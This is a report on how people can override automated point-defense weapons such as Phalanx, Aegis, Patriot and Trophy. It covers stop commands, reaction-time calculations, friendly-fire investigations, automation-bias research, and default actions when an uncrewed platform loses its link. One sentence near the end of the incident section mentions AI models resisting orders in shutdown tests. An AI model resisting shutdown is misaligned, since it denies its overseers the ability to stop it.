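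States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, but disagreement over definitions has slowed the talks ever since. In September 2026 negotiators in Geneva worked on a draft text. On the last day, according to 谭's account of the *Washington Post* report, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, including requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Each side brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Some of the deleted language resembled requirements that the Pentagon's 2023 directive already imposed on the US military.

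The September talks were not binding, but an agreement could lead to a binding treaty. 谭 wrote that governments would meet again in Geneva in November to discuss whether to pursue one. Experts cited in the *Post* report warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions outside human control, increasing harm to civilians and reducing accountability.

A requirement that people be able to stop the weapon may be easier to agree on than most, since the American, NATO and Chinese texts all contain some version of it. The difficulty will be agreeing on whether an operator must be able to halt the weapon during an engagement or only switch it off between engagements.

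## Building the override into a point-defense weapon

A person can stop a weapon mid-engagement only if the engagement lasts long enough for someone to notice a mistake and act. Navies have worked within that limit since 1980, when the US Navy first installed Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles just before they reach a ship. Engineers later adapted Phalanx to protect land bases from rockets and mortar shells. Two other systems are useful for comparison: Aegis, which links the radars and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, and Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armored vehicles from anti-tank weapons.

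An operator overrides a machine by halting or reversing what it is doing. Designers can build the override around a consent rule, under which the machine acts only if a person approves, or a veto rule, under which it acts unless a person stops it in time. If no human answer arrives in time, a gun's default action is to hold fire under a consent rule and to fire under a veto rule. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that air-defense systems have a mode for each rule.

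### From detection to firing on Phalanx

In automatic mode, Phalanx runs through the whole engagement without further orders. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) gives the sequence, and SIPRI adds how the computer decides what counts as a threat:

1. The radar searches the area around the ship and detects objects.
2. The computer checks whether each object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving.
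3. The radar tracks the objects that qualify as threats. If there are several, close-in weapons generally engage the most imminent one first.
4. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, or 3,000 a minute at small boats and similar threats.
5. The system assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, which last about 21 seconds at the higher rate.

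People control this sequence mainly through the conditions in the second step. Phalanx fires only at objects that are heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand. Like any automatic gun on a ship, it also needs sectors in which it cannot fire, so that it does not hit the ship's own masts.

None of these conditions tests whether the target is friendly or hostile. Many longer-range air-defense systems send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, but SIPRI notes that this equipment is uncommon on close-in weapons. Such a query can also only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, since silence does not prove that it is hostile. Phalanx therefore fires at a pattern of movement. On the open sea, an object flying straight at a warship at missile speed is very probably a missile, so the pattern is a good substitute for the hostile act that rules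 of engagement require. It is a worse substitute where friendly aircraft fly low and fast around the fleet.

The crew can run Phalanx in automatic or manual mode, and it has local and remote control panels, according to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a US Navy training text. The current version also has a camera and an infrared sensor. *Last line of defense*, a description by the manufacturer, RTX, says the control stations let operators track and visually identify targets before engaging them. The Navy added the optical sensor to deal with small boats, helicopters and drones. These are slower than missiles and easier to confuse with harmless traffic, so having a person check them is more feasible and more useful.

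Accounts differ on how crews normally use the gun. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that a person usually controls Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. SIPRI assumed that close-in weapons normally run automatically under supervision because they are the last line of defense. Horowitz's account deserves more weight because he knows the subject from inside the Pentagon, while SIPRI presented its view as an assumption. In a crisis, the gun may already be in automatic mode under either account, because a captain who expects an attack can order it before the first missile appears.

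### Engagement rules written in advance on Aegis

Aegis follows similar steps for a whole ship and many kinds of weapon. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. No crew could decide separately about each one in a heavy attack. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships, says Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency".

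The crew controls that automation with "doctrine statements". *Fire Control Systems*, another Navy training text, describes them as parameters that operators set to suit the tactical situation. Each statement defines an automatic action for targets that meet specific conditions. A made-up example is "if an unidentified object approaches from the east, below 100 meters and faster than 250 meters a second, assign a missile to it and fire". Another statement could have the same conditions but end with "alert the operator and wait". The first applies a veto rule and the second a consent rule, and both can be active at once for different targets.

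In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), military ethicist Jovana Davidovic explains that Aegis has four levels of autonomy, which a commander can mix according to the threat and the area. Davidovic describes this as translating the commander's intent into the system's behavior without having the commander make every decision. According to SIPRI, crews reserve the most automatic setting for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles, although Aegis can also carry out offensive missions.

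The technical difference between consent and veto can be small. In another American system, the Ship Self-Defense System, only the last step differs. In both modes, the system combines data from several sensors into a single track for each target and ranks the threats. It can then show the operator a recommendation to engage. In automatic mode, as the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains, it fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile, launches decoys, or combines these responses itself.

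Rules written in advance can outlast the situation they were meant for. A statement that suits a war zone could be dangerous if it is still active when the ship enters a crowded strait, so someone has to be responsible for canceling it. Army air defenders handle a similar problem by tying permissions to expected events. In a sample plan in the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), all the batteries start at weapons tight, and two move to weapons free only when the force engages the enemy's main body near a named line on the map.

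### Counter-rocket guns and Trophy on land

The land version of Phalanx is part of the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which the US military developed after troops in Iraq asked for protection in 2004. Its gun has to fire over populated areas and into airspace that aircraft use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the precautions. Operators constantly update the command computer with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. The computer uses these paths to calculate "engagement zones", the only areas in which the gun will fire once someone has activated it. The rounds self-destruct if they miss.

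The ship's gun can engage fast attack craft, but C-RAM, the land version, engages only incoming projectiles in the air. SIPRI thinks C-RAM has this limit because a wrong shot is more likely to cause harm on land. The commander decides when to activate the system, supervises it, and can deactivate it at any time.

Participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether people had time to intervene at such speed. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. The speaker was relying on a limit that people set beforehand, and did not claim that an operator could stop a mistaken burst. The speaker added that no incidents with collateral damage had been reported in 11 years. That record is encouraging, but it came from people presenting the system and covers a weapon that crews used under tight restrictions.

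Trophy gives a person even less opportunity to intervene. Its radar detects rockets and missiles, and its computer works out which ones would hit the vehicle. Trophy fires a blast of small metal balls only at those that would. Crews normally switch it on for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey.

All 17 vehicle-protection systems that SIPRI examined were designed to complete this sequence alone, because there is too little time for anyone to approve or supervise a shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher was at least 400 meters away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from within 10 meters. The crew can still override the system or shut it down manually, but to prevent a particular interception they must do so beforehand.

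Trophy also calculates where the shot came from. This comes too late to help the crew judge the interception, but it can help them decide whether to move or shoot back. The conditions for an interception concern only the projectile, so crews and commanders have to manage the danger to bystanders before they switch the system on. A speaker at the ICRC meeting knew of no reported civilian casualties from Trophy.

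It is less clear what Trophy does with no crew aboard. SIPRI, citing the ICRC meeting, reported that on an uncrewed vehicle Trophy shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. The ICRC's record supports a weaker claim. When a participant asked about this case, the speaker said that the system should not be used if communications were unreliable, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. This is an instruction to people, not evidence that the system shuts down automatically. A buyer who needs an automatic shutdown should ask for a demonstration.

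### What each stop command does

A stop order can mean several things once shots are in the air. US air-defense doctrine has separate commands for different cases, and operators can also change the weapon's mode or turn it off.

| Command or action | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | The firing sequence against one target | Missiles in flight; tracking |
| Cease fire | Firing on the target | Missiles in flight; tracking |
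| Hold fire | All firing, and missiles in flight if technically possible | Anything that no one can recall |
| Switch to manual | Firing without a person's approval | Search, tracking and approved shots |
| Power off | The weapon and its own sensors | Anything already in the air |

For a gun, "cease fire" and "hold fire" have nearly the same effect, because no one can call back a bullet. For missiles, the difference depends on how they find their targets. Some follow radar waves that the launching side bounces off the target, so the crew may be able to make them miss by switching off the radar. Others carry their own seekers and accept no instructions after launch. An engineer should check what "hold fire" can achieve with each type of ammunition on the platform.

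"Cease fire" can also refer to something the machine does by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older fact sheet, lists it as the last automatic function, after kill assessment. The gun then stops because it appears to have destroyed the target. A human order to cease fire has to work while the target is still coming, so a trial in which the gun stops after a successful shot does not test whether it would obey that order.

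Before the switch to manual, the gun fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. After it, each new shot needs the operator's consent. The specification should also state whether switching interrupts a burst that has already begun. If switching does not interrupt the burst, the gun may keep firing after an operator switches to manual in an emergency.

Cutting the power is the most drastic choice. Phalanx can supply radar data and fire-control support to the ship's other weapons, which lose that help if the crew turns off the whole mount. A command that stops the gun but leaves the radar running sacrifices much less, so an officer who is only in doubt can give it early.

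An operator also has to know which rule is in force. The Department of Defense directive requires displays that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. On a weapon with several modes, these displays may matter as much as the stop button, because an operator who believes the gun is waiting for approval has no reason to stop it.

### How much time a person has

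A simple calculation shows how much a veto can achieve. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship or missile.

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance at which this happens is roughly:

distance in kilometers ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in meters.

Each square root, multiplied by 4.12, gives the distance from that height to the horizon in kilometers. The 4.12 accounts for the curve of the Earth and the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. For an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, the two distances add up to 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometers. Dividing that total by the missile's speed gives the longest warning the radar can provide. A small uncrewed boat with its antenna at 5 meters would have a third less warning.

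| Illustrative case | Distance | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with antenna at 20 m | 27.6 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Boat with antenna at 5 m | 18.4 km | 61 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Last 2 km | 2 km | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

In 92 seconds, an officer on a well-trained crew can check the radar track against known flight plans, try a radio call, ask another ship's crew what they see and put the decision to the captain. A consent rule is therefore workable if there is only one missile.

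In 31 seconds, an officer can read a display and approve or refuse a recommendation, but has little time to investigate. The weapon also needs some of that time. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British air-defense missile, and the interceptor then has to reach its target. If four missiles arrive together, an officer who considers them one at a time has less than eight seconds for each.

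Seven seconds is enough time for an operator to press a button they already expect to press, and perhaps to react to an obvious fault, such as a gun turning toward a friendly ship. But the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 for every second the operator hesitates.

A person can respond to a simple signal in two seconds, but cannot realistically recognize a mistake, decide what to do and act before the engagement ends. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes these weapons as built for responses that "exceed human reaction times". At this range, they would be of little use if they had to wait for a person.

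Distance makes the problem worse. If the operator of an uncrewed boat is ashore and the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, sending the picture and returning the reply takes about half a second, not counting processing. That is more than a fifth of the time the faster missile takes to cover the last two kilometers.

Designers can gain time by raising the sensor. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 meters has a horizon of about 235 kilometers against the same missile, although its radar may not detect a missile that small at that range. The boat then needs a working link to the aircraft as well as one to its operator.

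Slow attackers leave far more time. A speedboat moving at 20 meters a second, or about 40 knots, takes 100 seconds to cover the last two kilometers. The ship in the example has less time than that against even the slower missile, counting from when it appears over the horizon. The speedboat is also the target most likely to have people inside. An engineer can therefore give the same gun a veto rule for missiles and a consent rule for boats, much as an Aegis commander sets different actions for different threats.

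### Moving control to before activation

The less time a weapon has to respond, the earlier people must make the key decisions. Against a fast missile, they choose the permitted speeds, sectors and target types before it appears, and they decide when to switch the gun on. With Trophy, people exercise almost all their control by deciding whether to activate the system and who may be near the vehicle.

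ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three things a supervisor needs to exercise the control that remains: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for taking control or deactivating the system. In the last two kilometers, Phalanx can give the supervisor a mechanism but not enough time to use it, so improving the mechanism would not help.

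The final veto still has a use, because an attack or a malfunction may continue after the first shot. An operator who is too slow to save the first wrong target may save the next one. The ICRC's 2016 background paper says that supervisors may be able to deactivate these weapons "following a malfunction or an unintended attack". The Pentagon's definition of operator supervision likewise allows for some damage before a person intervenes.

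A designer who accepts this will try to limit what can go wrong before a person reacts. Automatic mode can expire after a set time unless someone renews it, and the gun can pause after a set number of engagements. Either limit could stop the gun during a real attack and lose the vessel, a risk that is easier to accept on an uncrewed boat than on a crewed destroyer.

Limits also fail when they no longer fit the situation. An attacker may fly slower than the minimum speed, or a harmless aircraft may enter a zone that was empty when the operator drew it. In a 2019 paper, the ICRC found that restricting a system's task, environment, time and area makes its effects more predictable, but some unpredictability always remains because the surroundings trigger the weapon.

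### Whether early control is enough

Horowitz considers human control over Phalanx adequate. A commander authorizes the use of the gun to protect the ship, and an operator then decides to switch it to automatic, so people have exercised judgment twice before it fires. He compares this to launching a homing missile that no one can overrule afterward, where a person has still decided to use force and remains responsible for it.

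Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller made a legal version of this argument at the ICRC's 2016 meeting. He argued that people keep effective control if they can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law of war, even if no one physically controls it at the moment of attack. Otherwise, the weapon may be "unlawfully autonomous". A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for a ship in open water does well on this test, but the same gun may not in a crowded harbor, where having an operator beside it would not by itself fix the problem.

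Some critics of autonomous weapons also consider these defenses less troubling. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, acknowledges that systems like Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns.

Others consider the control largely nominal. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined five air-defense failures that involved aircraft and concluded that automation had reduced the operator's role while making what was left impossibly complex. Operators have seconds to judge whether the output of a system they only partly understand is right. Bode and Watts want new international law to require meaningful human control, with more attention to what a person can actually do in a specific attack. The study also catalogs 28 air-defense systems, and Bode writes in a summary of it that decades of using such systems have gradually lowered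 the standard of control that people accept.

Davidovic adds an objection that applies even when there is enough time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. When operators wrongly reject the machine's advice, the developers change the training or the display until operators accept it more often. This can make the system more accurate, but it also makes the operator's agreement weaker evidence of independent judgment. She argues that if a weapon works better without a person approving every shot, safety is a poor reason to require that approval.

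Much of the dispute is about which human decision counts. Horowitz and Schuller are right that a person who sets narrow limits and activates the gun in a suitable place has made a real choice, and a fast missile leaves no time for a better option. But Bode and Watts's criticism of the final veto is persuasive. A navy that justifies an automatic gun by the operator's ability to stop it is relying on the weakest part of the design, at least for the first shot.

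The argument for early control is harder to apply to uncrewed platforms. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes that the older systems were mostly defensive, often fixed in place and near their operators, and limited to set target types. A warship moves, but its crew stays with the gun and can see much of what is around it. An uncrewed boat can enter waters its operator may know only through its sensors, and the fixed list of targets is the only one of these limits sure to remain. Limits that are safe on a crewed ship may therefore need to be narrower on the boat, with automatic mode confined to areas that someone has recently checked.

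## How overrides have failed in service

Navies and armies have used automated air defenses in combat since the 1980s. In several well-documented cases, the people who could have overridden the weapon gave the order too late, gave the wrong order or gave none. They usually had minutes to act, far more time than an operator has against a fast missile in its last two kilometers.

### A gun that no one switched on

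On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. *Stark* carried a Phalanx gun, but it stayed in "stand-by" throughout the attack, according to the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out. The crew never switched the gun even to its manual anti-aircraft mode.

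The investigators reconstructed the last 20 minutes:

- **8:50 p.m.** The sailor who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet. The tactical action officer, who is in charge of the ship's defense, does not know.
- **9:01** *Stark*'s own radar picks up the jet, which other American units have been reporting for some time.
- **9:03** A sailor asks to send the pilot a standard warning. The jet is 43 nautical miles away. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait".
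- **9:05** The jet turns toward the ship from about 32 miles. No one in the combat information center notices.
- **9:07** The jet fires its first missile. The tactical action officer sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders an officer to the weapons console, where the ship's second-in-command is sitting.
- **9:08** The jet fires again. *Stark* sends its first radio warning, and a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers.
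- **9:09** Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

The crew therefore had about four minutes to respond after the jet turned, and about two after it fired. They knew it was an Iraqi fighter that could carry Exocets, and the captain had told the tactical action officer an hour earlier to watch it closely. The rules of engagement also allowed the crew to defend the ship. They made each commander responsible for protecting the unit and stated that US forces did not intend to "absorb a first attack". But the tactical action officer expected the jet to fly past.

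The captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterward that he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That worry was sensible, since the Gulf was full of other countries' aircraft. But requiring human consent to fire works only if someone is at the console to give it, and on *Stark* the gun's operator was away and the weapons officer's post was empty.

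Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Phalanx had been failing one test intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration since March 22. *Stark* also held a steady course when it needed to turn to give its weapons a clear shot.

Commanders changed the rules of engagement after the attack on the USS Stark. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both left the service, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

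### Two captains' decisions after *Stark*

Fourteen months later, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Captains in the area knew that *Stark* had waited and been hit, and the chairman's review in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) listed that attack among the events that had shaped the local situation. The review called the shootdown a "tragic and regrettable accident."

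The captain, not the Aegis system, decided to fire. Sailors reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship like an attacking fighter, while Aegis data showed it climbing. The captain gave the order between three and four minutes after hearing of a possible threat. The crew misjudged the situation even though the information on their screens was correct, and the remedies included work on displays and a Navy research program on decisions under stress. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented this one, because the captain approved it.

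In the *Missouri* incident, by contrast, no one had time to make a judgment. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew toward the battleship USS *Missouri*, which launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. By the usual account, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit *Missouri* but killed no one, and a British destroyer shot down the missile. *Jarrett*'s crew could have prevented the burst only by acting beforehand, for example by setting a no-fire sector that covered the battleship.

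### Patriot and the false missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air-defense missile system. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Late on March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a battery misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification query, got no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide.

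Almost everything that could have corrected the symbol was missing:

- Programmers had set very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types in use around the world and not just the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
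- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react fast, fire early and trust the system. The Register (2004) quoted a British minister's report describing the American troops as inexperienced. The inquiry summary more precisely describes the crew as fully trained, but in handling generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

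The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it fired on the Tornado under a separate permission to defend itself. It complied with the rules of engagement, which the inquiry found "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being shot down in self-defense. The shootdown is the clearest warning in the record for anyone copying a self-defense exception into a machine, because the exception takes effect when the machine's classification of an attacker is most urgent and least checked.

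British commanders responded by requiring each aircraft to confirm its identification signal with a controller after takeoff. They also ordered a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. These measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft flying without a signal, but they do not change how a battery treats one.

On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in an F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). A battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, apparently a false track. Its launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing. A superior ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". When the crew did so, the battery's computer fired because it was in automatic mode.

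By this account, no one on the ground meant to shoot. Standby was what actually kept the weapon from firing, and the order to prepare took the weapon off standby. A platform with several safeguards needs to display their combined effect, because an operator who sees only "standby" may not realize that a single command would make the weapon fire.

Outsiders sometimes caught such errors. The Register also published an eyewitness account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who burst into a room shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

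### The five minutes on *Gettysburg*

The most recent case, and one of the best documented, occurred on the night of December 21–22, 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile hit a jet, whose two aviators ejected just before impact and survived. The second missile missed another jet. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

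Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two F/A-18s appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew then took them for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's public version is heavily redacted, but it clearly shows that the captain decided to fire.

The ship's system for querying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this partly to a change of shift while the jets were returning. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had also been down for three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that a radar aircraft overhead had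 trouble with its own radar.

The investigators still held that the captain had enough information to know better. His decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

Officers on the carrier could have stopped the cruiser. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the strike group's commander exercises "command by negation", a veto rule between people. Subordinates act on their own authority unless the commander or the officer standing watch for the commander forbids it.

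As the shooting began, the strike group's lawyer saw that the supposed missile was marked as a friendly track, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the watch officer did not veto it with an order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that others did call for a cease-fire, but that the crew ignored or did not hear them. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late to prevent the second. But it would have protected the third jet, which otherwise depended on luck or someone's restraint.

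Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. The Associated Press reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The aviators told investigators that its motor burned out and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before exploding in the water. Both accounts could be true if the crew cut off the missile's guidance late in its flight. If so, this would be the only case here of a stop order that worked after launch.

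Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details need caution, though the investigation supports the main ones. By his account, one of *Gettysburg*'s operators recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through. He also says the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that has answered the encrypted query. That safeguard works only if the answer arrives, and software faults delayed some answers. The Tornado was shot down in a similar way. In both cases, an equipment fault meant that no answer registered from a friendly aircraft, and the missing answer counted against it.

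The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failings: too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up and persisting. *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy began 15 training initiatives, but it also spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis because the identification problem affected other ships too.

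### Why supervisors do not step in

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with decades of Patriot experience, to study what had gone wrong. CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published his account, describes the causes as a "complex mix of human and machine failures". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that automation changed the crew's work more than it removed it, and that people do the new work badly. Crews watch for hours while nothing happens, then must judge within moments whether a machine that is usually right has made a mistake.

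Hawley thought the Army had made this worse by drilling crews in set routines and teaching them to trust Patriot without question. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to. He wanted crews who understood the system well enough to know when to doubt it, which takes far longer than learning the drills.

Bode and Watts discuss the Patriot cases and Iran Air 655 alongside two later shootdowns of airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they argue that an operator must understand how the system picks its targets, understand the situation around it, and have a real ability to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of any of these. *Gettysburg*'s crew had more training and better equipment but did not know that a key part of it had failed.

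Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's cue over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students track a target and respond to events on a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Half of the students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew it.

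When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events about 3 percent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The first error resembles that of a crew that assumes its identification equipment would have alerted it, and the second resembles that of a crew that launches because the screen shows a missile symbol.

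A follow-up in 2000 by the same group and a colleague bears on the Navy's hope for forceful backup. Two-person teams made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but it did not help them notice what the machine had missed. The participants were students in a laboratory who, unlike an air-defense crew, had no reason to fear for their lives.

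In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a choice, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. A short course on a weapon's automation could therefore make its operators trust it more.

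Service culture also seems to matter. In a November 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and two colleagues contrasted the Army, which had taught Patriot crews to rely on automation, with the Navy, which used Aegis more skeptically. The following month, however, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on its own carrier's jets.

### Better crews, or less weight on the veto

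Officials have mostly interpreted this record as showing that operators need better override training and clearer displays, and the timings give this interpretation some support.

| Incident | Who or what initiated firing | Time available | What went wrong with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | No one; the gun was on standby | About 4 minutes after the jet turned | No one ordered the gun into action |
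| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain | 3 to 4 minutes | The captain gave the wrong order |
| *Missouri*, 1991 | Automatic mode | Seconds | No order could have come in time |
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery crew | About 1 minute | The crew fired when waiting would probably have corrected the error |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode | Unclear | An order to prepare released the weapon |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The captain | About 1 minute between shots | The captain gave the wrong order, and no veto followed |

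Only the *Missouri* case clearly depended on reaction time. A well-drilled crew on *Stark* could have manned the console, turned the ship and warned the pilot in four minutes. A display showing *Gettysburg*'s watch that the ship's identification system was down might have prompted someone to pick up the radio. Better drills and displays are ordinary improvements worth paying for.

The competing interpretation is that a veto lasting seconds is too brief for the responsibility that navies and armies place on it. If trained officers fail to correct a mistake in one minute or four, it is hard to believe that others will do so in seven seconds. The remedies have also been disappointing. More than a decade after Hawley's diagnosis of Patriot crews, investigators found that *Gettysburg*'s sailors relied too much on their equipment.

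These failures are a biased sample, because a crew that correctly refuses to fire rarely gets a long investigation. Air Force Times cites a count of more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage the US Navy since October 2023, and a Navy officer told TWZ that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Some of those crews must have held fire on friendly aircraft that briefly looked like threats. Without a count of such decisions, no one can say how often the human check works, although the known failures follow recognizable patterns.

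On balance, the two readings apply to different timescales. Training and displays can improve decisions that take a minute or more, which covers most of the incidents above. They can do little in the last seconds before impact, when responsibility has to rest with whoever set the weapon up. The British inquiry traced the Tornado's loss to such earlier choices. The Navy laid most of the blame for *Gettysburg* on the captain, even as it paid to fix software that had also misled other ships. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

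An uncrewed boat is harder to supervise in that its operator has no lookout to report a light on the horizon, as *Stark*'s did, and may learn of a failed sensor only if the boat sends an alert. But with no crew to lose, the operator can wait the extra half minute that might have saved the Tornado.

None of these weapons resisted an order, unlike some AI models in shutdown tests. *Stark*'s Phalanx would have stayed inactive all night, and the Patriot crew could have declined to launch. A perfect off switch would not have prevented any of the shootdowns, because no one with the authority to use it decided to in time.

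## Deciding what happens when a stop order is lost or forged

A stop order may never reach an uncrewed platform because the platform has lost contact with its operators, or it may come from someone who has no right to give it. The obvious remedies conflict. If the platform stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by cutting the link, but if it ignores every doubtful message, it may ignore a real order from its commander.

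### What to do when the link fails

A platform has lost link when it can no longer exchange messages with its operators. Distance, weather, a broken antenna or jamming can cause this, and the platform may be unable to identify which. It also cannot determine what messages, if any, it has missed. During a minute of silence, the operators may have had nothing to send, or they may have sent a ceasefire order that did not arrive.

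Designers therefore have to choose the default action in advance. Under a 2007 Pentagon safety guide for uncrewed systems, a craft that unexpectedly loses its command link should move into a predetermined state that its operators expect. There are five main options.

| Default action | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Brings the platform back to people who can control it | It may cross busy traffic or reveal where its base is |
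| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover and keeps the platform in a known area | It uses fuel and is easy to find and seize |
| Continue | A brief fault or jamming does not end the mission | No one can call it off if the situation changes |
| Disarm | The weapon cannot fire unsupervised, and operators can rearm it later | The platform and anyone it protects lose a defense |
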